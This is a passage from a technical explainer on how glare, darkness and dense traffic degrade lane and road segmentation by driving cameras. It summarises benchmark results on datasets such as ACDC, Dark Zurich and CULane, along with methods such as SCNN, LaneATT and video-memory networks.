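Software could subtract an even veil and restore the contrast, but it cannot remove the noise that the extra photons add. In the earlier example, the worn line was 10 photons brighter than the road, with a random variation of about 8. A veil of 0.5 candela per square metre adds 125 photons to both surfaces and raises the variation to about 18. Scattered light may also explain part of the very low contrast that Certad and colleagues measured in rain and glare at dusk, although their test cannot show how much.

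Light can also bounce between the surfaces of the lens, causing flare, which appears as streaks or haze around the lamp, and ghost images, which are pale discs or polygons. A ghost usually lies on the line from the lamp through the centre of the image, often on the far side, so a headlight at the upper left can put a pale patch on the road at the lower right. The patch moves when the lamp moves, while paint keeps its place on the road, but a network that processes one image at a time cannot use this difference.

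### Bright streaks on wet asphalt

Wet asphalt reflects more like a mirror than dry asphalt does, and its roughness stretches a headlight's reflection into a long streak pointing towards the camera. Bi, Cheng and Kou (2021), in *A Robust Lane Detection Associated with Quaternion Hardy Filter*, tested edge-based lane detection on 27 dashboard videos from the United States and Korea, including rainy and snowy nights. On a rainy night, their baseline method mistook a streak of car light for a lane line. On a snowy night, it marked the outline of a navigation screen as a lane line and missed the real one on the right. Neither detector in the paper used a neural network, but a network's early filters also respond to edges.

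A headlight's reflection on a wet road could mislead steering. If a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and an oncoming headlight is 0.65 metres above it, 50 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the left, a perfect mirror would show the reflection 34 metres ahead. A rough wet surface spreads the reflection into a streak towards and away from the camera. Seen from above, the streak follows the straight line from the camera to the lamp, so it is 1.4 metres to the left at 20 metres ahead and 2.8 metres to the left at 40. The true lane line stays 1.75 metres to the left. A network that mistook the streak for the lane line would place the line 35 centimetres too far right at 20 metres and more than a metre too far left at 40.

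The streak runs straight down the image, whereas a lane line on a straight road slopes unless it is directly beneath the camera. A network that uses the whole length of a line could therefore reject the streak, but one that relies on a small area has little information to tell the two apart. Streaks do less harm to road-surface segmentation, because a wrong patch a few pixels wide barely changes the overlap score.

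### Vehicles as pairs of lights

By day, a network can recognise a car by its outline, windows, wheels and the shadow beneath it. At night, an oncoming car may appear only as two saturated spots with a dark gap between them, and the network has to infer the rest. At 50 metres, the car is 36 pixels wide in the image and its lamps are about 28 pixels apart. Two motorcycles side by side can produce nearly the same pattern, and a single lamp may belong to a motorcycle or a car with a broken headlight. Glare also tends to hide the lower edge of the car's body, which shows where the road surface ends.

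In *NightLab*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) show a night scene in which a strong segmentation network labelled a motorcycle as a car and its rider as a pedestrian. To correct such errors, they added a second network that processes difficult regions at higher magnification. They trained the region-selection software to include enough of the surroundings, because a close crop of the rider without the motorcycle still looked like a pedestrian.

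### Networks trained by day and tested at night

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) contains 4,006 images of Swiss roads in fog, rain, snow and at night, 1,006 of them at night. Each image has a counterpart taken on the same route by day in clear weather. The night images are split into 400 for training, 106 for validation and 500 for testing. The labels use the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of daytime street scenes. There is no class for lane lines or other road markings, and paint is labelled as road.

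HRNet scores an mIoU of 80.4 per cent on Cityscapes, but when trained on Cityscapes alone it reached only 20.6 per cent on the night images. An older network, RefineNet, reached 29.0 per cent. The researchers suspected that the newer networks had overfitted to their daytime images. The next table shows the IoU of a third network, DeepLabv3+, on selected classes at night and, for comparison, in rain.

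| Class | Trained by day, tested at night | Trained and tested at night | Trained and tested in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 73.0 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Pavement | 20.8 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Car | 48.9 | 85.0 | 90.4 |
| Bus | 13.9 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| Truck | 0.9 | 8.3 | 67.7 |
| Motorcycle | 10.5 | 35.6 | 54.6 |
| Person | 19.2 | 67.4 | 70.8 |
| Sky | 6.6 | 84.2 | 98.6 |
| Mean of all 19 classes | 25.0 | 59.2 | 73.5 |

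When its training included night images, the network segmented road surface better at night than in rain, fog or snow. It also found most car pixels, but it still did much worse on large vehicles and motorcycles. Trucks probably scored low partly because there were too few examples, since training on all four conditions together raised their score at night from 8.3 to 24.7.

The mean is a poor measure of how useful the segmentation is for driving because it weights sky and road equally. The improvement in sky from 6.6 to 84.2 added 4 points to the mean, while the improvement in road added about 1.

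Darkness causes only part of the large drop from day to night, and some of the drop must be ordinary domain shift. A DeepLabv3+ trained on ACDC's rain images scored 46.0 at night, 21 points more than one trained on Cityscapes, although neither set was meant to teach it about night. The rain images came from the same camera model and country as the night images, and they contain reflections and low contrast.

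*Dark Zurich* is an older and smaller night test. For *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020) drove the same loops through Zurich by day, at twilight and at night, and labelled 201 of the night images, 151 for testing and 50 for validation. A RefineNet trained on daytime images scored 28.5 per cent on the test images. They then adapted the network without any night labels. It first trained on daytime images that software had restyled as twilight. Next, it labelled real twilight photographs, and its daytime predictions for the same places were used to correct mistakes. Finally, it trained on those labels and on images restyled as night. The adapted network scored 42.5 per cent.

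They also tried brightening the night images without changing the network, but every method lowered the score. CLAHE, the contrast method from the section on shadows, lowered it from 28.5 to 23.0. Two learned brightening methods gave 22.4 and 17.9, and software that turned night images into imitation daytime ones gave 7.2. The brightened images are clearer to people but still look unlike the daytime images the network was trained on.

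*NightCity* labelled many more night images, 2,998 for training and 1,299 for validation. Deng and colleagues found and corrected many wrong labels among the validation images. With full training on night labels, their system scored about 10 points higher than the dataset's original baseline. In their experiments, adapting daytime networks without night labels worked poorly, which they attribute to day and night scenes differing too much.

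### Pixels that people cannot label

Segmentation scores are reliable only if the ground truth is right, which is doubtful for black or saturated patches. Dai and Van Gool (2018) left such pixels out of their scores in *Dark Model Adaptation*, which avoids wrong labels but also removes the hardest parts of the test. BDD100K used its normal labelling procedure for night images, and Sakaridis and colleagues found severe errors, such as sky marked as building, in about 70 per cent of its 345 labelled night images.

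Professional annotators labelled ACDC in two stages. They first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the night image. They then used the daytime photograph of the same place and the video around the night frame to add labels and correct mistakes. A second image, the invalid mask, marks every pixel whose label changed between the stages. Pixels that stayed unclear received no label and do not count. Across all four conditions, about 15 per cent of pixels had no label after the first stage, and the annotators labelled half of these in the second. In Dark Zurich, which used a similar procedure, the mask covers about a quarter of the labelled pixels.

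The daytime photograph shows buildings, kerbs and road that darkness or glare hid at night. It does not show cars that were there only at night, so annotators have to rely on the video to label vehicles behind bright headlights. The ground truth is therefore probably least complete for the vehicles whose headlights cause the glare.

The mask also allows a rough estimate of how much accuracy is out of reach from a single image. Sakaridis and colleagues rescored DeepLabv3+ with full credit for every pixel that the mask marks as unreadable. The night score rose from 59.2 to 67.1 per cent and the rain score from 73.5 to 75.0. This cut the gap between night and rain from 14.3 points to 7.9, so almost half of the original gap came from pixels that people could not read either.

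### Results in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved the scores of networks trained without night labels, but night is still the hardest of ACDC's four conditions. The table compares current results with older ones.

| Night test | Network and training | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | HRNet, daytime images only (2021) | 20.6 |
| ACDC | HRNet, labelled images of all four conditions (2021) | 65.3 |
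| ACDC | LiDSeg, labelled images of all four conditions (2026) | 54.9 to 56.0 |
| Dark Zurich, validation | HRDA, an earlier method without night labels | 42.1 |
| Dark Zurich, validation | Ultra, without night labels (2026) | 52.8 |
| Nighttime Driving | RefineNet, daytime images only (2018) | 35.2 |
| Nighttime Driving | Ultra, without night labels (2026) | 59.3 |

*LiDSeg* (2026) aims at efficient segmentation and scores lower at night than the larger HRNet. *Ultra* (2026) trains image restoration and segmentation together. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports the same two scores, 52.8 and 59.3, for a different method. The Dark Zurich validation set has only 50 images, all from one loop, and Dai and Van Gool's test set, Nighttime Driving, also has 50. Small differences between methods mean little on such small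 sets. Even the same network can get different scores on the same test. For the daytime RefineNet on Nighttime Driving, Dai and Van Gool measured 35.2 per cent and Sakaridis and colleagues measured 31.5.

Networks trained only on clear daytime images have also become much more robust. *FRIEREN* (2025) reports a network that scored 81.9 per cent on Cityscapes and 61.9 per cent on ACDC, which covers fog, rain and snow as well as night. That is a drop of 20 points, compared with 45 points for HRNet in 2021 (from 80.4 to 35.3). A good part of the old gap therefore came from the networks and their training rather than from information missing in the images.

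Colour seems to be unreliable at night. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (2025) trained several networks on Cityscapes and tested them on Dark Zurich and ACDC's night images. The versions with input derived only from brightness did better than the ordinary ones. This may be because lamps tint everything they light and noise is often worse in colour than in brightness. The methods against shadows in the previous section instead discard brightness and keep colour ratios, so a designer who wants one network for day and night cannot simply adopt either approach.

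### Separating darkness from glare

Among 2025 papers, *See through the Dark* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to treating underexposure and overexposure separately, though for a related task, occupancy prediction. Its system, LIAR, divides the space around the car into blocks 40 centimetres wide and predicts which contain something and what it is. LIAR estimates how brightly each part of the image is lit, and brightens the image only if the whole picture is dark by daytime standards. In underexposed areas, it draws on information from better-lit pixels farther away. In overexposed areas, it gives extra weight to a second pass over the image features when it builds its map of the road.

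The researchers added these parts one at a time to a baseline that scored an mIoU of 13.4 per cent on real night scenes.

| Version | mIoU |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 13.42 |
| With selective brightening | 14.39 |
| With the part for underexposed areas | 14.11 |
| With the part for overexposed areas | 14.88 |
| With all three | 15.31 |

Overexposure may matter more than underexposure, since its remedy gained 1.46 points and the one for underexposed areas gained 0.69. But both remedies also enlarge the network, which could account for part of the gains. Removing only the lighting information while keeping the enlargement lowered the scores by 0.49 and 0.24 points. These drops are fairer measures of the remedies, but they are small for a test with 15 night scenes. Brightening every night image instead of only the dark ones lowered the score from 14.39 to 14.08, which fits the poor results of brightening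 on Dark Zurich.

Wu and colleagues also tested darkness without added glare, using a benchmark that artificially darkens camera images, lowers their contrast and adds noise at three strengths. An earlier network, FlashOcc, scored 49.7 per cent on drivable surface at the mildest strength and 34.3 per cent at the strongest. Its score for cars fell proportionally more, from 19.1 to 11.0 per cent. This shows that darkness alone can do serious harm, but artificial darkening does not reproduce real headlight beams, and there is no matching test that adds only glare.

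The masks in ACDC and Dark Zurich mark unreadable pixels but don't show whether they were black or saturated. For ACDC's night drives, the researchers also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen, so the images contain no light scattered by dirty glass and no reflections of the dashboard. Production cameras usually look through the windscreen, so scores on ACDC may understate the effect of glare on an ordinary car.

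The scores for individual classes are consistent with this. Sakaridis and colleagues found that classes which usually look dark or are poorly lit at night, such as buildings, vegetation, traffic signs and sky, are harder to segment at night than in fog, rain or snow. Headlights fill few pixels and affect mainly the road and vehicles around them, so a mean over 19 classes mostly measures the effect of darkness. Glare would show its effect most clearly on the lane line next to oncoming traffic, but these tests have no class for lane lines. CULane scores lane detection separately at night and in dazzling light, but on different scenes.

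A cleaner test needs only a dark road and a parked car facing the camera. Researchers could photograph the same lane lines with the car's headlights off and then on, on both dry and wet asphalt, and score the lines and the car separately. Errors with the headlights off would come from darkness, and any additional errors with them on would come from glare.

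## Why does dense traffic make lanes and road hard to segment?

In dense traffic, vehicles block the camera's view of lane lines. Shadow and glare often leave a faint trace of the paint in the image, but the pixels contain no information about paint hidden behind a lorry, so no exposure setting or contrast filter can recover it. The network has to infer the hidden line from visible fragments, neighbouring vehicles and the usual geometry of roads.

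### How much of the road traffic hides

A vehicle at least as tall as the camera hides all the road directly beyond it. Suppose the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and drives in the middle of a straight lane 3.5 metres wide. Its sides are 0.9 metres from the centre of the lane and the lines are 1.75 metres from it, so both lines disappear behind the car at about 1.9 times the distance from the camera to its rear bumper.

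| Traffic | Speed | Gap to the car ahead | Lines visible up to | Driving time to that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing motorway | 25 m/s | 50 m | 97 m | 3.9 s |
| Dense motorway | 25 m/s | 15 m | 29 m | 1.2 s |
| Slow queue | 3 m/s | 8 m | 16 m | 5.2 s |

Queued traffic hides the most road, but the car takes over five seconds to reach the hidden part. Lane keeping is harder in fast, tightly packed traffic because the car reaches the hidden road sooner.

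Vehicles in the next lane mainly hide the lane lines on their far side. A van 4.5 metres long, 10 metres ahead in the left lane, hides the far line of that lane from about 12 to 29 metres ahead. On a straight road it does not hide the left line of the car's own lane, which lies between the camera and the van. This occlusion therefore matters more for changing lanes than for staying in one.

### Typical errors

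Networks that label individual pixels tend to draw broken lane lines. *LOID* (Agrawal, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024) shows scenes in which YOLOPv2, a network that detects vehicles, road and lane lines together, marks the visible paint well but leaves gaps where vehicles cover it. Software that processes the network's output then has to work out which fragments belong to the same line.

A network may also mistake other things for lane lines. Kerbs, lorry tyres and the dark strip beneath a lorry all form long edges parallel to the lane. In the same scenes, another network, LaneNet, marked lane-like structures across the image. If a lorry 2.5 metres wide drives in the middle of the left lane, its tyres run 50 centimetres outside the car's own left line. If the network mistakes the tyres for that line, the calculated midline moves 25 centimetres towards the lorry, and the false line moves whenever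 the lorry drifts.

A network can trace a lane line correctly and still give it the wrong label. SCNN, for example, treats the four lines around the camera car as separate classes. If another car cuts in and hides the left line of the lane, the network may give that line's label to the next line to the left, which is still visible. In a 3.5-metre lane, the calculated midline then shifts 1.75 metres left, onto the hidden line.

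When a network segments vehicles by class, two overlapping cars form a single region because both are labelled "car". This happens even with perfect labels, and separating the cars takes instance segmentation, which gives each vehicle its own mask. It is an error, however, when the network also labels the road between two cars as car. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes leave at most 1.7 metres of road between them. At 100 metres, that strip is 17 pixels wide with the camera assumed earlier, about one cell of SCNN's coarse grid. Mislabelling the strip barely changes the IoU for road, even though the lane line runs down the middle of it.

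### SCNN: passing evidence along the line

Pan and colleagues designed SCNN to infer occluded parts of the scene by passing information along the rows and columns of its coarse grid.

The grid has 36 rows and 100 columns, with 128 numbers in each cell. The downward pass leaves the top row unchanged. It runs a small convolution over that row, replaces negative results with zero and adds the rest to the second row. It then runs the same convolution over the updated second row, adds the result to the third, and continues to the bottom. As a formula:

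X′₁ = X₁, and X′ⱼ = Xⱼ + f(K ∗ X′ⱼ₋₁) for j = 2, …, 36.

Xⱼ is row j before the update, and X′ⱼ is the same row after it. K is the set of learned weights, which is the same for all rows, ∗ stands for convolution, and f replaces negative values with zero. SCNN then repeats the procedure upwards, rightwards and leftwards, so that each cell can receive information from every other cell.

A simplified example shows why the order matters. It has one column, one number per cell and a weight of 0.8, and a vehicle hides the line in rows 3 to 5.

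| Row | Evidence before the pass | Rows updated one after another | All rows updated at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 (hidden) | 0 | 1.44 | 0.8 |
| 4 (hidden) | 0 | 1.15 | 0 |
| 5 (hidden) | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.74 | 1 |

Updating the rows of a feature map in order, each from the updated row above it, carries evidence of a lane across the whole gap hidden by vehicles in one pass, while updating all rows at once moves that evidence only one row.

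The width of the convolution also matters because most lane lines slant across the image. A convolution 9 columns wide lets evidence move up to 4 columns sideways per row. Pan and colleagues tested different versions of these choices on CULane.

| Version | F1 at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Plain network | 63.2 |
| With one more ordinary convolution layer | 64.0 |
| Downward pass, width 5 | 68.6 |
| Downward and upward passes, width 5 | 69.4 |
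| All four directions, width 5 | 70.4 |
| All four directions, width 9 | 71.6 |
| All four directions, width 9, all rows or columns updated at once | 65.2 |

The downward pass alone accounted for 5.4 of the 8.4 points gained. The last two rows of the table give the strongest support for the mechanism, because both versions have the same number of weights but the one that passes evidence over long distances scores 6.4 points higher. Widening the convolution from 9 to 11 columns added only 0.1 points, and running the passes on the network's final output instead of on an inner layer lowered F1 to 68.8.

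The ablation used the whole test set, so it does not show how much of the gain came from handling occlusion better. F1 rose by 8.7 points on CULane's crowded frames and by 7.5 on normal ones, which suggests that SCNN made detected lines more continuous in general.

### Whole-lane anchors and global attention

SCNN is slow. *Keep your Eyes on the Lane* (Tabelini, Berriel and colleagues, 2020) lists it at 7.5 frames per second, compared with 171 for a mid-sized version of the paper's own network, LaneATT, which ran on newer hardware. LaneATT starts from 1,000 candidate lines and collects features for each one from every row of the grid that the line crosses. If a lorry hides the middle third of a lane line, the matching candidate still has evidence from the other two thirds.

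This does not help when the whole line is hidden, so LaneATT adds global attention. For each candidate line, a small layer calculates a weight for every other candidate, and the network adds the weighted sum of their features to the candidate's own. The candidate for a completely hidden line can then include information from the visible lines beside it, which usually run parallel to it.

LaneATT reached an F1 of 76.7 on CULane. Removing attention, which compares candidate lines, lowered F1 to 75.8, while taking features from a single point for each candidate instead of from the whole line lowered it to 64.9. Collecting evidence along the line therefore mattered far more than comparing lines, at least on a test set where most lanes are partly visible.

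### Using several video frames

A line that a vehicle hides now may have been visible a second ago, so video methods carry features forward from earlier frames. Many shift these features to account for the car's own movement. Jin and Kim (2024), in *OMR*, found that an earlier method, which used only the previous frame, estimated motion poorly in hidden areas. Their network keeps a running memory and also predicts a mask of the vehicles and people that may cover the lines.

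Jin and Kim report two measures of stability besides F1. A true lane present in two successive frames counts as flickering if the network detects it in only one of them, and as missing if the network detects it in neither. The table gives results on OpenLane-V, a video dataset with about 20,000 test images.

| Network | Input | F1 | Flickering | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLRNet | Single images | 78.9% | 5.4% | 22.4% |
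| GANet | Single images | 80.1% | 4.8% | 19.8% |
| OMR (2024) | Video | 83.6% | 1.6% | 16.2% |
| SIGMA-Lane (2026) | Video | 83.8% | 1.8% | 16.2% |

OMR cut flickering by two thirds compared with GANet, but cut missing lanes by less than a fifth. Memory fills short gaps in detection, but many lanes that a network misses for longer stay missed. Some of these lanes are not hidden by vehicles, since OpenLane-V also contains bad weather, poor light and unmarked crossroads. Using video does not guarantee an improvement, as an older video method, MMA-Net, missed 46.1 per cent of lanes.

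A network's memory of earlier frames can also preserve errors. *SIGMA-Lane* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose memory follows the rule hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, where h is the memory, x is the set of features from the current frame, and A and B are weights. When a lorry hides a lane line, features from the side of the lorry enter through x and remain in h. If A is 0.8 and the lorry adds one unit of error per frame, the error reaches 3.4 after five frames and approaches 5 if the lorry stays. Once the lorry has gone and the line is visible again, the error takes ten frames, or half a second at 20 frames per second, to fall to about a tenth of its value.

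SIGMA-Lane multiplies x by 1 − m, where m is the estimated probability that a vehicle covers that spot. A second gate then limits how much of the current frame the network mixes back in. Removing both gates raised the missing rate by 7.4 points, whereas erasing a fifth of the vehicle mask changed the scores very little. Corrupting the memory along vehicle edges raised the missing rate from 16.2 to 18.2 per cent with the gates and from 23.6 to 36.7 per cent without them. SIGMA-Lane matched OMR on lightly occluded frames and scored 2.8 points higher in mIoU on both moderately and heavily occluded ones.

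The gates keep errors out but add no evidence. In the example, useful memory fades as fast as error, and only 1 per cent remains after 20 hidden frames. A trained network can retain some features for longer, but it cannot recover paint that no frame recorded. In a queue, the vehicles ahead and alongside move with the car and hide the same areas around it for minutes. Video helps much more when another car cuts across the view or a gap opens between two lorries.

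### Using the paths of other vehicles

In a queue, the positions of other vehicles help show where the lanes are, because drivers usually keep between the lines. *TF-Lane* (Xie, Xia and Yang, 2026) feeds a network the positions of up to 30 road users over the past 20 frames, converted to the car's current viewpoint. It gives the most weight to vehicles in a 60-degree sector ahead, then uses attention to combine the vehicles' paths with the lane features from the cameras.

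Adding this module to four existing networks that map lanes around the car improved all four. For MapTR, mean average precision, a detection score that summarises precision and recall, rose from 51.5 to 55.6. The newer MapTRv2 gained less, from 62.2 to 63.5. These scores cover all scenes, not just crowded ones. The experiments also used vehicle tracks from the datasets, and a car's own tracker would make more mistakes in a queue, where vehicles hide each other too.

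The researchers trained a third network, LaneSegNet, with traffic paths but tested it without them. It scored 34.3, compared with 33.0 without the module and 35.0 with traffic paths in both training and testing. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained without live traffic data, so most of the benefit seems to have come from better training.

### Tests that isolate occlusion

Crowded frames usually differ from empty ones in more than occlusion, for example in location and time of day. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this by changing only the traffic. They chose frames with clearly visible lines, 420 from CULane and 380 from BDD100K, and pasted vehicles onto the road. Their system, LOID, then found the vehicles, cut them out and redrew the road with an inpainting network, which fills holes in an image from the surroundings. YOLOPv2 segmented the lane lines in the original, pasted and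 redrawn versions of each frame.

| Version of the frames | CULane IoU | CULane recall | BDD100K IoU | BDD100K recall | BDD100K precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 34.5% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 68.4% | 82.8% |
| Vehicles pasted in | 24.6% | 29.1% | 44.2% | 47.3% | 85.6% |
| Vehicles replaced by inpainting | 30.2% | 37.2% | 53.3% | 60.2% | 81.9% |

Pasting vehicles into the images reduced IoU by more than a quarter in both datasets. The loss was entirely in recall, because the network marked fewer line pixels but those it marked were as accurate as before. Inpainting recovered a little over half of the lost IoU. Supplying perfect vehicle positions did not improve the result, so the remaining loss came from the inpainting and segmentation steps.

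Agrawal and colleagues also trained a separate segmentation network on 1,000 CULane frames with pasted vehicles and labels that continued through them. Its IoU on occluded CULane frames was 27.3 per cent, compared with 24.6 for YOLOPv2, but on BDD100K it reached only 13.4, compared with 44.2 for YOLOPv2. Ordinary domain shift probably explains much of the drop between datasets. Jin and Kim had more success pasting moving vehicles into training videos, which raised F1 from 92.9 to 93.6 per cent on another video dataset, VIL-100.

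*K-Lane* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2021) sorts 15,382 real frames from Korean cities and motorways by the number of hidden lane lines. Its networks use lidar instead of a camera, so darkness and glare do not affect the comparison. The table gives pixel-level F1 for a network with global attention and for a plain convolutional network.

| Hidden lines in the frame | Frames in the dataset | Global attention | Plain convolution |
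|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,443 | 82.9 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 2,660 | 81.4 | 72.2 |
| 2 | 2,112 | 82.3 | 70.9 |
| 3 | 793 | 78.7 | 65.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 374 | 75.9 | 63.5 |

With one or two lines hidden, the attention network lost almost nothing, while the plain network lost up to 4 points. This is stronger evidence that global attention helps under occlusion than LaneATT's small overall gain. A stricter score also requires each line to be identified correctly. With four to six lines hidden, the plain network's strict score was 4.5 points below its ordinary score, while the attention network's was only 0.4 points below, so attention also helped keep lines from being mistaken for their neighbours.

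The results may not apply directly to cameras, because the lidar is on the roof, where it can look over some cars that would block a camera behind the windscreen. The grades are also based on the number of hidden lines, not on how much of each line is hidden.

### When an inferred lane is safe to use

Arguably, an inferred lane is only a guess, and a driving system should not steer by it. Benchmarks cannot fully resolve this concern because annotators often infer the positions of hidden lines too, so a network can match the labels and still misplace the actual lines.

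LOID's test is more informative because its labels come from the original frames, before vehicles were pasted in. On BDD100K, inpainting raised recall from 47.3 to 60.2 per cent, while precision fell from 85.6 to 81.9. If these figures were calculated over all pixels pooled together, about 70 per cent of the extra line pixels were on real paint. A similar calculation for CULane gives about two thirds. The extra pixels were therefore much more accurate than chance but less reliable than detections of visible paint.

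A system can infer a hidden stretch of lane line more reliably if the line reappears beyond the vehicle blocking it. Suppose a road curves with a radius of 300 metres and a vehicle hides 20 metres of the line. If the line is visible at both ends, joining them with a straight segment gives an error of at most 17 centimetres. If only the near end is visible, extending the line straight ahead gives an error of 67 centimetres after 20 metres, which is most of the 85 centimetres that a car in the middle of its lane has to spare. Inferring the line between two visible pieces usually works well for the planner, and so does extending it a short distance if the system corrects the extension as the car moves forward.

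*Occlusion-Aware 2D and 3D Centerline Detection for Urban Driving* (2023) builds a similar distinction into its training labels. It labels each centreline, the middle path of a lane, as visible, hidden but recoverable, or invalid, depending on how much of it other objects hide and whether the surroundings give enough context to recover it.

Inferring the hidden road is dangerous when it differs from what the visible part suggests. A lane may end behind a lorry, or temporary lines at roadworks may shift to one side. A network that has learned to extend smooth lines will predict that the old lane continues. The paths of vehicles ahead can reveal the new layout, but only if their drivers follow it.

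Crossroads are a simpler test of whether a network draws lines where it shouldn't. CULane's crossroad frames contain no labelled lanes, so every detection there is false. In Pan and colleagues' comparison, the plain network drew 2,060 false lines and SCNN, which passes evidence along the line, drew 1,990, so that technique barely helped. The mid-sized version of LaneATT drew 1,330, so a network can infer lanes better on ordinary roads without drawing more false lines at junctions.

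Assumptions about how lanes look can also fail without any traffic. *LVLane* (Rahman and Morris, 2023) shows that UFLD, a fast row-wise detector, did poorly on Las Vegas streets after training on either TuSimple or CULane. Some of those streets have widely spaced round markers called Botts' dots instead of painted lines. UFLD's training also includes a penalty based on the assumption that most lanes are straight, which helps with hidden lines but can cause errors where the layout is unusual.

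Filling in hidden areas of road surface is wrong, because a car cannot drive on the road under another vehicle. When Pan and colleagues added SCNN's passes to a street-scene segmentation network, it labelled the bonnet of the camera car as road, because training had ignored those pixels and road information spread into them from above. A planner can use an inferred lane line that passes behind a lorry, but it needs the lorry's pixels to stay labelled as lorry.

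A driving system can also leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead so that it has less to infer. On the straight road in the first table, increasing the gap from 15 to 50 metres lengthens the visible part of the car's own lane lines from 29 to 97 metres.

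## Which conditions are hardest on recorded roads?

On CULane, the dataset most lane detection papers use, current networks lose the most accuracy where the road has no visible lane lines. Glare and night are next and about equally hard, followed by dense traffic and then shadow. The order differs on other datasets, partly because they contain few images of each condition and partly because they measure different tasks.

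### CULane scores since 2017

The table compares SCNN, the 2017 network that passes evidence along the rows and columns of its grid, with GFSR, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026. The GFSR figures are for its best version, which uses DLA34 as its backbone (the network that extracts features from the image). The gap is how many F1 points a category scores below normal driving. The shares of the test set come from a chart by Pan and colleagues.

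| Category | Share of test frames | SCNN | GFSR | SCNN's gap | GFSR's gap | Part of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 27.7% | 90.60 | 94.27 | – | – | – |
| Arrow | 2.6% | 84.10 | 90.50 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Shadow | 2.7% | 66.90 | 83.53 | 23.7 | 10.7 | 55% |
| Crowded | 23.4% | 69.70 | 80.22 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 33% |
| Curve | 1.2% | 64.40 | 77.71 | 26.2 | 16.6 | 37% |
| Night | 20.3% | 66.10 | 76.55 | 24.5 | 17.7 | 28% |
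| Dazzle light | 1.4% | 58.50 | 75.99 | 32.1 | 18.3 | 43% |
| No line | 11.7% | 43.40 | 55.39 | 47.2 | 38.9 | 18% |

The remaining 9 per cent of frames show crossroads, where false lines fell from 1,990 to 880.

In 2017, shadow and night were about equally hard, with F1 scores less than a point apart. The score for shadow is now 7 points higher than the score for night. Gaps to normal driving tend to shrink as the normal score nears its maximum, so the distance from a perfect score is a useful second measure. That distance fell by 39 per cent in normal driving, 50 per cent in shadow and 42 per cent in dazzle light, but by only 35 per cent in crowded frames and 31 per cent at night. By this measure, night and dense traffic have improved more slowly than normal driving.

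A shortage of night images is unlikely to be the main reason, since about a fifth of CULane shows night scenes. Wang and colleagues also trained GFSR on only 55,698 of the 88,880 training frames, because they removed near-duplicates. Progress on shadow may have come from networks that combine evidence along the whole line, since paint in shadow is usually still in the image. Random colour changes during GFSR's training may also have helped. Neither explanation has direct support, because the published comparisons do not isolate the shadow frames.

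The no-line category is hardest by a wide margin, but its scores are the most difficult to interpret because the annotators had to infer where the lines were. A network loses points for placing an unpainted line in a different position from the annotators', even if both positions would be safe to follow.

Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *SAMIRO*, reported a higher total F1 than GFSR's, 81.64 against 81.46. They trained an existing detector, CLRerNet, with an added penalty that keeps its features close to those of a network pretrained on general photographs. Its gaps followed the same order as GFSR's, at 9.9 points in shadow, 13.6 in crowded frames, 17.4 at night, 18.6 in dazzle light and 36.9 without lines. The difference between the two totals means little, since CLRerNet itself scored 81.12 in Wang and colleagues' comparison and 81.43 in Lee and colleagues'. Cai, Dong and colleagues (August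 2026), in *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection*, reported 79.09 for a different detector, up from 78.95 before their changes.

### How far chance could change the order

Of the 34,680 test frames, about 490 show dazzle light and 940 show shadow, compared with 7,000 at night and 8,100 in crowded traffic. With only about 490 frames, the dazzle light score could easily have been different if the cars had driven on other days.

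A rough calculation treats each frame as one trial that either succeeds or fails. F1 is not exactly a success rate, but lanes in the same frame tend to succeed or fail together, so the frame is a reasonable unit. The 95 per cent margin of error is then

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of frames. For GFSR in dazzle light, p is 0.76 and n is 490, which gives about 3.8 points either way. The table adds the range of scores that Wang and colleagues got when they tried GFSR with six different backbones.

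| Category | Approximate frames | Margin of error | Scores across six backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 8,100 | ±0.9 | 79.4 to 80.2 |
| Night | 7,000 | ±1.0 | 75.9 to 76.6 |
| Shadow | 940 | ±2.4 | 81.8 to 84.2 |
| Dazzle light | 490 | ±3.8 | 72.0 to 76.0 |
| Curve | 420 | ±4.0 | 75.6 to 79.1 |

The last column instead shows how much each score changes with the network, because all six versions processed the same frames. This range is also widest for the smallest categories. The DLA34 version in the first table has the highest dazzle score of the six. The other five versions score 1.4 to 3.9 points lower in dazzle light than at night.

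The true margins are probably wider, since neighbouring frames from one video are nearly identical. If the dazzle frames came in groups of ten from the same stretch of road, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the 490 frames would carry as much information as 89 independent ones, and the margin would grow to about 9 points. The group size and correlation are assumed. Pan and colleagues do not report how many separate stretches of road each category covers, so finding the real values would require going back to the videos.

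Small categories can also mislead researchers about their own improvements. *PoseDriver* (2026) lists results for three sizes of LaneATT, the anchor network from the previous section. The middle version scored 1.6 points higher than the smallest on total F1 and 10.1 points higher on shadow, but the largest scored 1.8 points lower on shadow than the middle one. Researchers who compared only the two smaller versions could have concluded that a larger backbone fixes shadow errors.

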